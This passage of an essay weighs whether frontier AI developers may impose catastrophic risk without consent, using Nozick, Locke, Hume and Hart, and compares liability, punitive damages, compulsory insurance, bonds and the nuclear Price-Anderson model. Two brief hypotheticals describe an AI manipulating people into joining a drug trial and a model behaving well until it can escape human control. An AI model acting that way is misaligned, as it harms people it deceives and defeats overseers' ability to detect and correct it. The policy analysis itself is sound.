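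The comparison with Russian roulette is inexact, because nobody knows the odds for AI as they do for a revolver, and because AI might cure many diseases. But Russell's complaint about permission doesn't depend on the odds.

People consent expressly when they say they agree or sign an agreement. They consent tacitly when they stay silent, or act in a certain way, where everyone understands this as agreement. Consent is hypothetical when people never agreed but supposedly would have if asked.

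### Express consent

Most people who sign up for a chatbot click a button to accept its terms of service. This is express consent, but only to what the terms cover, usually matters such as payment, personal data and permitted uses. A chatbot user hasn't thereby agreed to a chance of extinction, just as a man who signs a consent form for a knee operation hasn't agreed to lose a kidney. The danger may also come from a model the company hasn't built yet.

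A company could ask users to agree to a sentence accepting the risk that its next model will kill them. Warren says consent must be clear-headed and informed, and he thinks Nozick and Nozick's anarchist critics both accept this. People can give such consent without knowing the exact risk. A volunteer in an early drug trial, for example, can agree to an unknown danger if the doctors tell him that it is unknown. But using AI may not teach people much about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026, and one of its researchers said that using AI seemed to increase people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

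Even perfectly informed consent covers only the person who gives it. A passenger who knowingly gets into a drunk driver's car may lose his right to complain about a crash, but he can't give up a pedestrian's rights. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 27% of Americans have never used AI. That is roughly 70 million adults, not counting children or people in other countries. If a model endangers everyone, consent from all the developer's customers would not change the developer's obligations to these people.

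### Tacit consent

Locke relied on tacit consent because few people expressly agree to obey a government. In section 119 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory tacitly agrees to obey its laws while there, even if they are only travelling on the highway. A developer might similarly argue that people who use AI, or who live where companies build it, have accepted its risks.

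The philosopher David Hume answered Locke in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He pointed out that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. Staying on board doesn't show that the man accepts the captain's authority. The comparison fits AI even better, because a peasant who saved enough money could move abroad, but nobody can move away from a worldwide disaster.

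The American philosopher A. John Simmons accepts that silence can be consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he imagines a chairman who tells a company's board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed. Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count as consent. The table shows how they apply to three things that people do. The conditions are a useful test of what people consent to when they click "I agree", even though clicking isn't silence.

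| Simmons's condition | Accepting terms of service | Using AI every day | Living where AI is built |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person knows that the situation calls for consent | Yes, but only to the terms | No | No |
| There is a known period and method for objecting | Yes, before clicking | No | No |
| It is clear when the period ends | Yes | No | No |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Yes, for the product | Quitting may be easy, but doesn't remove the risk | No, and moving doesn't remove the risk |
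| Objecting doesn't have very bad consequences | Usually | Not if a job requires AI | Not if it means leaving home |

Clicking "I agree" comes closest to consenting to the risks of AI because the company has asked a question, but the question is about the product rather than those risks. Daily use is much further from consent. When board members stay silent about a proposed meeting day, their silence counts as consent because an objection could have changed the day. By contrast, someone who deletes a chatbot account still faces the same chance of a worldwide disaster, so keeping an account tells us little about whether a person accepts that chance.

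A developer could reply that paying customers help fund the next training run. This may weaken the complaint of a customer who understands the danger, just as a man who invests in a leaking gasworks next to his house has less reason to complain about the leak than his neighbours do. But someone can help pay for something dangerous without agreeing to be harmed by it, and the investor hasn't accepted the risk on his neighbours' behalf.

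Nozick had little respect for tacit consent. On page 287, he jokes that it isn't worth "the paper it's not written on".

### Hypothetical consent

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious man after a car crash because the man can't answer and would almost certainly say yes. If he wakes up and says no, the surgeon can't continue, even if a reasonable patient would have said yes. Many of the people AI endangers can say whether they accept the risk, and some have already refused.

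The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave another reason for caution in the 1970s. Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know its value, and on Tuesday he discovers that it is worth far more. It would be unfair for a court to force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have accepted that price on Monday. Dworkin concluded that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

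A developer might argue that any sensible person would accept a small risk of death in return for a cure for ageing. Even if the offer is good, this shows only that people have a reason to accept it, not that they have done so. Asking what people would accept is more useful for judging general rules, such as traffic laws, that must apply to everyone and cannot be negotiated with each person. Charles Fried, the legal scholar whose proposal Nozick compared with payment for exposure, used hypothetical agreement this way.

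### Fried's pool of risks

Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because the alternative is a system that forbids all such risks. Each person gives others the right to endanger him slightly while they pursue their own aims, and gets the same right in return.

Imagine a town of 1,001 drivers, each of whom exposes every other driver to a one-in-10-million chance of death each year. Each driver faces a total risk of one in 10,000 from the other 1,000. The risks he imposes on them add up to the same amount, so nobody imposes more risk than he faces.

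Nozick treats the pool as a more practical alternative to paying people for exposure to risk, but objects on page 77 that it is unfair to children. A child killed by a car never gets the benefit of driving. It doesn't help much that every adult faced the same risk in childhood, or that children who survive can later endanger other children.

The pool works badly for frontier AI even if we leave children out. If a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, the developer would impose 8,200 expected deaths, 82 million times as many as one of the town's drivers imposes in a year. The developer could offer everyone else the right to train a similar model, but that right is worthless to anyone without billions of dollars. Very few children will grow up to run an AI company, whereas a child in the town will probably grow up to drive a car.

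Developers might point out that they and their families would die too. This shows that they take their own risk seriously, but it doesn't make the risk reciprocal. A man who juggles live grenades on a crowded bus also endangers himself, but the other passengers get nothing in return for the danger they face.

George Fletcher, another legal scholar, used reciprocity to decide when accident victims deserve compensation. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), he contrasted two planes that collide in the air with a plane that crashes into a house. Pilots expose one another to similar risks, but people on the ground don't pose a similar risk to planes. By this test, a frontier developer may have only a weak complaint about a rival's training run, since each exposes the other to similar risks. People who have no part in developing AI may have a stronger complaint because, like the people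 in the house, they bear a risk they don't impose on others.

### The principle of fairness

People who never consented might still owe something to those whose work benefits them. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed this in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). He argued that when people limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint scheme, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Hart used this idea, which became known as the principle of fairness, to explain why people might have to obey rules they never agreed to.

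Nozick rejects the principle on pages 90 to 95, using several examples:

- **The broadcasts.** A neighbourhood's other 364 adults find a public address system and give everyone a day on which to play music and tell stories over it. You sometimes open your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes, but you would rather have had no broadcasts than give up a day. Nozick thinks you needn't take your turn.
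- **The swept street.** Each day a different neighbour sweeps the whole street. You can't avoid the benefit, and Nozick asks whether you must imagine dirt as you walk so as not to be a free rider.
- **The books.** Someone throws books into people's houses, perhaps because throwing is good exercise, and then demands payment. You owe him nothing, even if you have no better use for the money.

A defender might limit the principle to people who gain more than they contribute. Nozick replies that this still isn't enough, because the person who gains least might have to do as much as those who love the broadcasts. That person might also want the neighbours to support a different project, such as reading the Talmud on the air, and joining the existing project would make it harder to change.

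A person who sees AI summaries he never asked for in his search results is like the householder who receives books he didn't order. A chatbot subscriber has accepted a benefit, but he pays for it. Neither seems to owe it to the developer to bear the dangers of its next model.

Hart's principle also fits AI poorly because a developer that races to build a model isn't limiting its own freedom for everyone's benefit. The principle might be more useful to developers that agree to pause, since they could complain about a rival that enjoyed the extra safety while continuing to train larger models. Nozick would say that their agreement gives them no right to stop the rival, though they might have that right if the rival endangered them.

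The American political theorist George Klosko offers a stronger defence of the principle in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992). He argues that Nozick's examples work because the benefits are trivial. People may have to contribute to a scheme if its benefits are worth the effort to them, it shares benefits and burdens fairly, and it supplies something everyone needs whatever else they want. National defence is a standard example. When neighbours take turns guarding a town against raiders, a man who never takes a turn can't easily excuse himself by saying he never asked for protection.

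Simmons answers that receiving a benefit is different from accepting it. A person accepts a benefit by trying to get it, or by taking it willingly and knowing the burden it puts on others. The man in bed may have done neither. This distinction is reasonable for music and clean streets, but it seems too generous to him if the raiders would otherwise have killed him.

Klosko's version could in principle require people to accept danger, since a town's guards risk their lives. An AI company might therefore argue that its models are necessary for defence against hostile countries, or for curing diseases that threaten everyone. This argument is worth taking seriously when the need is real and no safer method would meet it. It is much weaker when the company keeps most of the profit and strangers bear most of the danger, because the scheme then doesn't share burdens fairly. Foreigners also have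 little reason to accept the risk of a model that defends only the developer's country. People can't yet owe anything for cures the company only hopes to discover.

### Public buy-in and the polls

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on dangerous technology, published a petition called the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do so "safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, several Nobel laureates and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

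Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description fits the first condition better than the second, since people could refuse to accept a technology scientists considered safe. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that nobody building these systems had asked humanity for permission and said that the institute had, though its poll covered only 2,000 American adults.

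The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll in which 64% of respondents thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until they could prove it safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition, and it briefly described unfamiliar terms to people before asking their views, so the exact figures may depend on the wording.

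Other pollsters have also found that few people want AI companies to continue as they are. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that a quarter of 2,140 American adults surveyed in September thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. In a Quinnipiac University poll that month, 30% of Americans said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

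Most people don't want a permanent halt, however. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* made 1,007 likely American voters choose between pairs of policies in June 2026:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

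These answers suggest that many Americans would accept AI development on certain conditions. But if their agreement depends on safety standards, a developer can't rely on it before those standards exist. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an operation by a qualified surgeon hasn't agreed to let a first-year student do it. A poll answer also isn't consent, since most people who answer a pollster don't think they are giving up a right.

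### Can a majority consent for everyone?

A referendum would be more serious than a poll, because voters would know they were making a decision. Locke thought a majority could bind a minority, but only because everyone had first agreed to join the society and accept the majority's decisions (sections 95 to 99). Nobody has made such an agreement with the whole world. Even a unanimous American vote would represent only about 4% of the people a worldwide disaster would kill.

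Nozick takes a stricter view. On page 89, he denies that anyone has a right to do something provided that 51% or 85% of others agree to it, so nobody can give a majority such a right.

He makes a similar point in "The Tale of the Slave" (pp. 290–292). A master gradually treats a slave better and eventually hands control of him to the master's 10,000 other slaves. They later let the man vote with them on what he must do, though his vote matters only if theirs are exactly tied. Nozick asks at what point the man stopped being a slave. Many people would answer that an equal vote counts for more than Nozick allows, but even they might hesitate to let a majority risk a dissenter's life.

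The same reasoning limits a majority that wants to stop AI. When he signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, Bengio said that the public should have a much stronger say in decisions about its future. Nozick argues on pages 268 to 270 that being affected by a decision doesn't always give someone a right to a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her choice will greatly affect all of them, but the five don't vote on whom she should marry. On this view, a majority can't justify stopping a harmless AI project merely by opposing it, or exposing an unwilling minority to a serious danger by approving it.

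This makes "strong public buy-in" an odd requirement for a follower of Nozick, though it is easier to defend as a political safeguard. A developer that had to persuade most of the public would need to explain the risks, and officials who followed Rabinowitz's approach could use the vote to choose rules fairly. The *Statement on Superintelligence* doesn't specify how to measure buy-in or which countries would have to give it. *AISN 65 measuring automation and superintelligence* recounts that the policy writer Dean Ball and others criticized the lack of detail about how to carry out a prohibition, while the blogger Scott Alexander and others defended the value of stating a consensus.

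### Could one refusal block everything?

If majorities can't consent for other people, a developer seems to need everyone's agreement, which it would never get. Even if only one person in a million refused, that would be 8,200 people.

Some people might also refuse in order to be paid more. Suppose a developer expects to make $10 billion from a model, and everyone in the world would accept $1 for the risk. The payments would cost $8.2 billion, leaving $1.8 billion. The last person to sign could demand almost all of that, and if two people did so, the project would collapse. Requiring unanimous consent would give great power to anyone willing to hold out, and it could also paralyze ordinary activities.

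Refusing consent is simpler in a hospital than in AI development because the patient stops only his own operation. A man who blocks a training run may also delay a cure that a dying woman wants. Nozick would still not give their claims equal weight. Her disease doesn't violate her rights, and she has no right to make a company invent a cure, but the training run might violate his rights. Her willingness to take the risk doesn't entitle her to put his life at risk.

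A person who refuses a risk keeps whatever complaint he had about it, but his refusal doesn't make the risk any larger. On page 88, Nozick says that anyone may act in self-defence to stop a man whose methods of punishment put others at high risk, and he doesn't require the defender to get a majority to agree. If a training run had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, a single person who refused would have a serious complaint, even if everyone else had consented. If the chance were one in a trillion, a billion refusals would probably not justify force.

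## Can liability, insurance or bonds make a risky project permissible?

One of Nozick's options for risky acts is to allow them and make people compensate anyone they injure. Someone who refuses to accept a risk may still have little to complain about if the developer can pay for any damage, but a developer that has run out of money can't compensate anyone.

### Nozick on people who can't pay

On page 78, Nozick asks whether others may stop someone from doing something risky because he couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. A man with no savings and no insurance might drive for forty years without hitting anyone. Fining him for driving uninsured would punish someone who has harmed nobody, but if he is left alone and does hit someone, the victim has to pay for her own injuries. Nozick takes both complaints seriously. Because so many acts carry some risk, a society that banned all the uninsured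 ones would hardly be free. But he also asks, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?"

On page 115, Nozick works out what would follow if a ban on uninsured driving were legitimate, though he never says that it is. Under the principle of compensation, the people who imposed the ban would have to compensate anyone it disadvantaged. A poor man who needs his car for work could use the money to buy insurance and drive legally, so the cheapest way to compensate him would almost certainly be to provide the insurance. A minimal state would therefore give some poor people liability insurance, which looks like a welfare programme. Nozick ends the passage with an exclamation mark, which he says "stands for my surprise".

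A frontier developer couldn't claim free insurance under this rule. It helps only people who can't buy cover without hardship, and only when a ban on the act would seriously disadvantage them. The owners of a company that can't afford to insure a training run can usually earn a living in other ways.

Under ordinary company law, shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Nozick thinks customers, lenders and workers can accept this limit by contract (pp. 133–134), but a stranger whom the company injures has not agreed to it, so the company's liability to him is unlimited. Nozick adds that the company will "presumably" choose to insure against such claims, but this is doubtful.

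### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they can't pay the damages a court might order. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) uses a mathematical model to show how this affects people's behaviour before any accident happens. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he would lose everything either way.

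Suppose a company worth $50 billion plans a training run that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm.

- **Expected harm:** 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion
- **The most the company can expect to pay:** 1% × $50 billion = $0.5 billion

The remaining $9.5 billion of expected harm falls on other people. If the run would earn $4 billion, the company expects to gain $3.5 billion, even though the total expected harm is two and a half times what the run would earn. Shavell's model predicts that companies in this position will take on too many dangerous projects.

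They will also spend too little on safety. A $1 billion precaution that halved the chance of disaster would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, but the company's expected payment by only $0.25 billion. The company would therefore save money by not taking it.

The company also has little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion, and 95% of that would pay for losses the company could otherwise leave to its victims. Nozick's presumption that companies will insure themselves is therefore least reliable for the companies that could do the most damage relative to their wealth.

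Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that negligence gives judgment-proof companies a stronger reason to be careful. If the precaution cost $0.4 billion, a strictly liable company would refuse it, because taking it would save the company only $0.25 billion. Under negligence, the company would take the precaution, because that would remove its liability altogether and save it $0.5 billion.

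Nozick's unlimited liability would help by letting victims claim against shareholders. If the shareholders had another $450 billion that courts could reach, the expected payment would rise tenfold to $5 billion, which is still half the expected harm.

Some developers could pay the damages from some large accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a liability of $20 billion, which he took to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. He was less confident about smaller developers, whose wealth consists mostly of staff and ideas. A much larger disaster, such as one that killed a million people, would bankrupt any of them, since the damages at $10 million a life would be $10 trillion.

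### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil wants American courts to treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. These activities are dangerous even when done carefully, so the law makes people strictly liable for the harm they cause.

Weil thinks negligence is too narrow for AI. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car. In an AI case, a court might similarly ask whether the developer ran the standard safety tests, but not whether it should have trained the model at all. Since nobody yet knows how to make very powerful models reliably safe, a developer could follow the best current practice and still cause a disaster. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that liability should be the main way of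 governing AI, not a stopgap until regulators take over.

A bankrupt company can't pay even under strict liability, so Weil adds punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and can't find enough volunteers. It manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer can afford to compensate them, but the accident also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people and might have done something far worse. Weil would make the developer pay for that larger risk as well.

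Courts could charge for a $1 trillion disaster in advance by dividing that sum among the near misses they expect for each disaster.

| Near misses for each disaster | Extra damages for each near miss | Could a company worth $50 billion pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | Yes |
| 100 | $10 billion | Yes |
| 20 | $50 billion | Only by giving up everything it has |
| 10 | $100 billion | No |

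Weil recognizes this limit. Punitive damages can deal with harms 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss if there are 1,000 warning shots for each catastrophe, but they probably can't deter the worst risks if there are only ten. A model that behaved well until it was strong enough to escape human control might give no warning.

Developers might also learn to prevent the warnings without preventing the disaster. In the online discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepted that this could happen and replied that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is linked to the large one. If the only practical way to stop a kind of accident is to make the model more honest, punishing that accident also makes a catastrophe less likely. But if a developer can stop it by blocking a few words, the punishment does little to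 reduce the larger risk. Courts would need a good understanding of AI to tell these cases apart.

Rothbard also favoured strict liability, but he would have trouble with the punitive damages, because they charge a developer for an attack that never happened. Nozick could accept them more easily, since he considers making people pay for exposing others to a risk. But ordinary punitive damages go to the person who sues, and everyone else who faced the danger gets nothing. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests putting part of the money into an AI safety fund. That might reduce future risks, but it isn't compensation in Nozick's sense. Sharing $1 billion among everyone alive would come closer, though each person would get only about 12 cents.

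### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. By February 2026, he favoured requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

Compulsory insurance makes people pay for more of the risk before anything goes wrong. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, his expected liability is $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000, and he may decide the activity isn't worth it.

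The effect of insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can verify the company's precautions. If an insurer could confirm that the company in the earlier example had halved its risk, a fair premium for full cover would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the company would willingly spend $1 billion on the precaution. If the insurer couldn't tell, the premium would stay the same and the insurer would pay for any disaster. Shavell's earlier model implies that a fully insured company would then take no care at all. Compulsory insurance could then be worse than leaving the company uninsured with its own $50 billion at stake.

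No insurer sells $1 trillion of cover. Trout estimates that American property and liability insurers have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital in total, and they need it for hurricanes, fires and car crashes. If the company bought $20 billion of cover, its expected cost would rise from $0.5 billion to about $0.7 billion, which is 7% of the expected harm.

Trout still thinks a well-designed insurance requirement could make developers more careful. It would apply only to catastrophes and to the few most advanced developers, who would each need at least about $2 billion of cover. Developers couldn't use a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, since such an insurer would have little reason to be strict. Trout would prefer them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each member would then have a reason to watch the others, because it would share the cost of their accidents.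 He thinks a requirement for $100 million of cover with many exclusions would achieve little.

### Bonds posted in advance

A developer could instead deposit money with a court or trustee before a training run. Victims could claim it after an accident, and the developer would get it back if nothing went wrong. This partly answers Nozick's worry about people who never harm anyone, since a harmless developer would lose only the use of its money for a while, whereas it would not get an insurance premium back.

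Shavell's 2005 analysis of minimum asset requirements helps to explain how bonds would work. If a project has a 10% chance of causing $100 million in harm however careful people are, its expected harm is $10 million, so it is worth doing for a firm that would gain $15 million but not for one that would gain $5 million. A bond of slightly more than $50 million deters the firm that would gain $5 million, because its expected loss would exceed its gain. But the bond also excludes a firm that would gain $15 million and can raise only $20 million, even though that firm could afford full insurance at a fair premium of $10 million.

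Bonds work better than insurance when insurers can't see how careful a firm is. In that case, insurance would make the firm less careful, while a bond keeps the firm's own money at risk.

A $50 billion bond would do little to change the incentives of the company in the earlier example, since it would already lose that amount in a disaster. The bond would mainly stop it from moving the money out of victims' reach. If investors put up another $200 billion, the company and its investors would have $250 billion at stake and an expected loss of $2.5 billion. That loss would still be only a quarter of the expected harm, though the investors would have a strong reason to ask about safety.

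Officials would also have to decide when to return the bond. The risk from a car journey ends when the driver parks, but criminals might misuse an AI model years after its release. Nobody could collect a bond after human extinction, so Soares's apocalypse insurance would pay people beforehand.

### The nuclear model

American nuclear power plants already combine compulsory insurance with a promise to pay more after an accident. According to Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the law of that name, passed in 1957, sets up these layers:

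1. The owner of each plant site buys $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds $15 billion.
3. A 5% surcharge on those payments can bring the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Congress decides whether to pay for anything beyond that.

The owners pay the shared amount only after an accident, and never more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The private insurance is cheap, with an average 2025 premium of about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

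In return for the limit on what they owe, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims may get their money sooner than in an ordinary lawsuit. After part of a reactor melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses. The accident cost insurers about $71 million, and no American accident has yet used the shared payments.

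Trout (2024) proposed a similar system for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit and would have to carry insurance, and victims could claim only against them. The nuclear industry's shared payments would be harder to copy because there are few frontier developers. Five companies would each have to promise more than $3 billion to match the nuclear total.

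The limit is also far below what a bad accident could cost. The Congressional Research Service notes that damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan exceeded $90 billion. The liability limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. As *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out, a cap on liability doesn't limit the risk of harm.

A cap would make the judgment-proof problem worse. If the law limited AI developers' liability to $16.3 billion, the training run would cost them at most $163 million in expected damages, compared with $500 million for the single company without a cap. Weil rejects the nuclear model for this reason. He thinks that model makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, while he wants liability to prevent catastrophes. He adds that engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody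 can write rules that would make frontier AI safe.

### Which remedies are libertarian, and which are subsidies?

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | How it fits libertarian theory |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, unlimited liability | The developer and its owners | Well, since people pay for the harm they do |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer | Partly, if imposing a risk requires payment |
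| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through premiums | Uneasily, since it restricts people who have harmed nobody |
| A bond | The developer, while its money is tied up | Also uneasily, but a harmless developer gets the money back |
| Shared payments after an accident | All the companies in the industry | Well if they agreed to share, badly if the law forces them to |
| A cap on liability | Victims or taxpayers | Badly, since it is a subsidy |

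Supporters of the nuclear liability cap may be right that the industry couldn't have started without it, but that doesn't show the cap was fair. On page 79, Nozick suggests allowing pollution only if those who benefit would be willing to pay enough to compensate those it harms. A company that needs a cap because nobody will accept its full liability seems to fail this test. Taxpayers could still choose to support a valuable technology, but Nozick wouldn't let a government force them to, or force victims to support it by giving up their claims.

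Compulsory insurance is harder to classify. If insurers can set their own prices, nobody subsidizes the developer. But requiring insurance means stopping uninsured people who might never hurt anyone, and Nozick left open whether a government may do that. If developers didn't form a mutual, Trout would threaten to make insurance companies cover them jointly. A libertarian should object to this, because the insurers haven't endangered anyone.

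### AI insurance and AI law in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, insurers covered many small AI accidents without mentioning AI in their policies. Trout reported in 2025 that ordinary business policies would probably pay for most of the problems seen so far, such as a chatbot's false statements, partly because courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour. These policies were less likely to cover catastrophes, because they almost always exclude war, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure.

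Insurers have since begun to exclude AI explicitly. In August 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that they seemed to be preparing to do so. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through policies for general liability and professional mistakes, and that most customers hadn't checked whether they were still covered. Many other policies still don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard, in which this omission could lead to disputed claims.

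Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reported that Harbor, a San Francisco startup, had raised $10 million. Harbor plans to monitor its customers' AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. This may help a business whose agent orders the wrong parts, but $10 million is tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe.

Trout estimated that a few specialist insurers might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a premium of 6% to 10% of the amount covered. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million and would pay for 0.03% of a $1 trillion disaster. He expected insurers would probably refuse to sell cover well above $500 million.

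Anthropic gave investors a similar warning when it prepared to sell shares to the public, saying that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of insurers (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, October 2026). Its insurance hadn't fully covered even its $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright case.

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, urged the American government to help build a strong AI insurance market so that businesses would adopt AI faster. Whether this help is acceptable on libertarian grounds depends largely on its form. Publishing information about accidents would help insurers set prices, but paying for their largest losses would be another subsidy.

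Lawmakers have considered several changes to liability:

- **European Union.** In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. A separate directive on defective products, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt, covers software, including AI. A company can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could excuse many failures of frontier models.
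- **United States Congress.** In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs or missing warnings.
- **California.** A law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but doesn't require liability insurance.

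### Would compulsory insurance shut out small firms?

A large company can pay a high premium more easily than a startup, so an insurance requirement might protect the largest developers from competition. Shavell replies that firms, unlike individuals, can often borrow against their future profits. A firm whose project is worth more than its expected harm should therefore be able to borrow enough to pay a fair premium.

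However, AI premiums may not be fair. Suppose a startup expects to earn $10 million from a project that has a 1% chance of causing $300 million in harm. The expected harm is $3 million, so the project is worthwhile. But at Trout's prices, the insurance would cost at least $18 million, and no sensible bank would lend the startup the money. The insurers might be right to charge this much, since the startup may be wrong about the 1%, but if they are merely being cautious, requiring insurance prevents a good project.

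Trout would reduce the problem by exempting all but the most advanced developers, or by letting smaller firms carry less cover. This is sensible as long as small firms can't build equally dangerous models. If a small firm can, its size doesn't justify leaving strangers to bear the risk.

### Can insurers put a price on the risk?

Insurers price car insurance using millions of past claims, but they have no record of AI catastrophes, and models change every few months. Trout discusses the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers will be able to tell a careful AI company from a careless one, since they have struggled to do so with cybersecurity.

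Trout replies that insurers can manage a risk without measuring it precisely. They can refuse to cover a company until it adopts certain precautions, just as some refuse to cover cyberattacks unless staff use two-factor authentication. They can also charge more for larger-scale operations. Such crude prices might discourage developers from releasing models too widely or too quickly, even if they didn't reward careful work.

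He also compared how insurers had handled other catastrophes. They have done fairly well with dangers they knew about, such as nuclear accidents, even when they had little data, but badly with dangers they hadn't considered, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments also failed to foresee those events. AI catastrophe is now at least partly a known danger, because so many people have warned about it.

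This argument defends insurance well as a way to discourage some risky projects, but less well as a way to improve safety. Insurers would need to judge a developer's precautions, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest how hard that is. Without better tests, insurers might make developers complete checklists that have little to do with the danger. Trout has an interest in the answer because he works for a company that insures AI, although the company didn't fund the research.

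### Can victims prove who caused the harm?

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that a developer was careless, but they still have to prove that its model caused their injury. That may be simple if an AI-controlled car hits someone. It is much harder if a criminal used three different chatbots to plan an attack, or if a developer published research that helped a careless rival. Weil concedes that courts would be unlikely to hold the developer that published the research responsible, even if the research greatly increased the danger. He thinks other policies have to deal with such harms.

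Some cases need only better legal rules. In the nuclear system, a victim doesn't have to work out whether the reactor's owner or its supplier was at fault, because the owner bears all the liability. The new European directive lets courts presume that a product caused an injury when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim can show that it is likely. Developers usually have the records that would settle the question, even if they consider the presumption unfair.

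Group lawsuits could help when a model does a small amount of harm to many people. Nozick proposed something similar for pollution (p. 80). If a factory does 20 cents' worth of damage to every American, nobody will sue for so little, so he suggested letting any law firm sue on the public's behalf and share out the money.

Liability, insurance and bonds don't help the victims of an engineered virus if nobody can discover which company's model helped design it. A fund like the nuclear industry's could pay them without identifying the company, as long as AI was clearly involved. Nozick could accept this if the developers had agreed to contribute. If the government forced them to, a careful developer might have to pay for a rival's disaster, and Nozick's theory would require a further reason for that.

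## What if each developer's risk is too small to forbid?

A lawsuit or an insurance policy usually deals with one company at a time, but people face the combined risk from all frontier developers. Each developer might keep its own risk low enough that nobody may forbid it, even as the total becomes high enough to alarm everyone.

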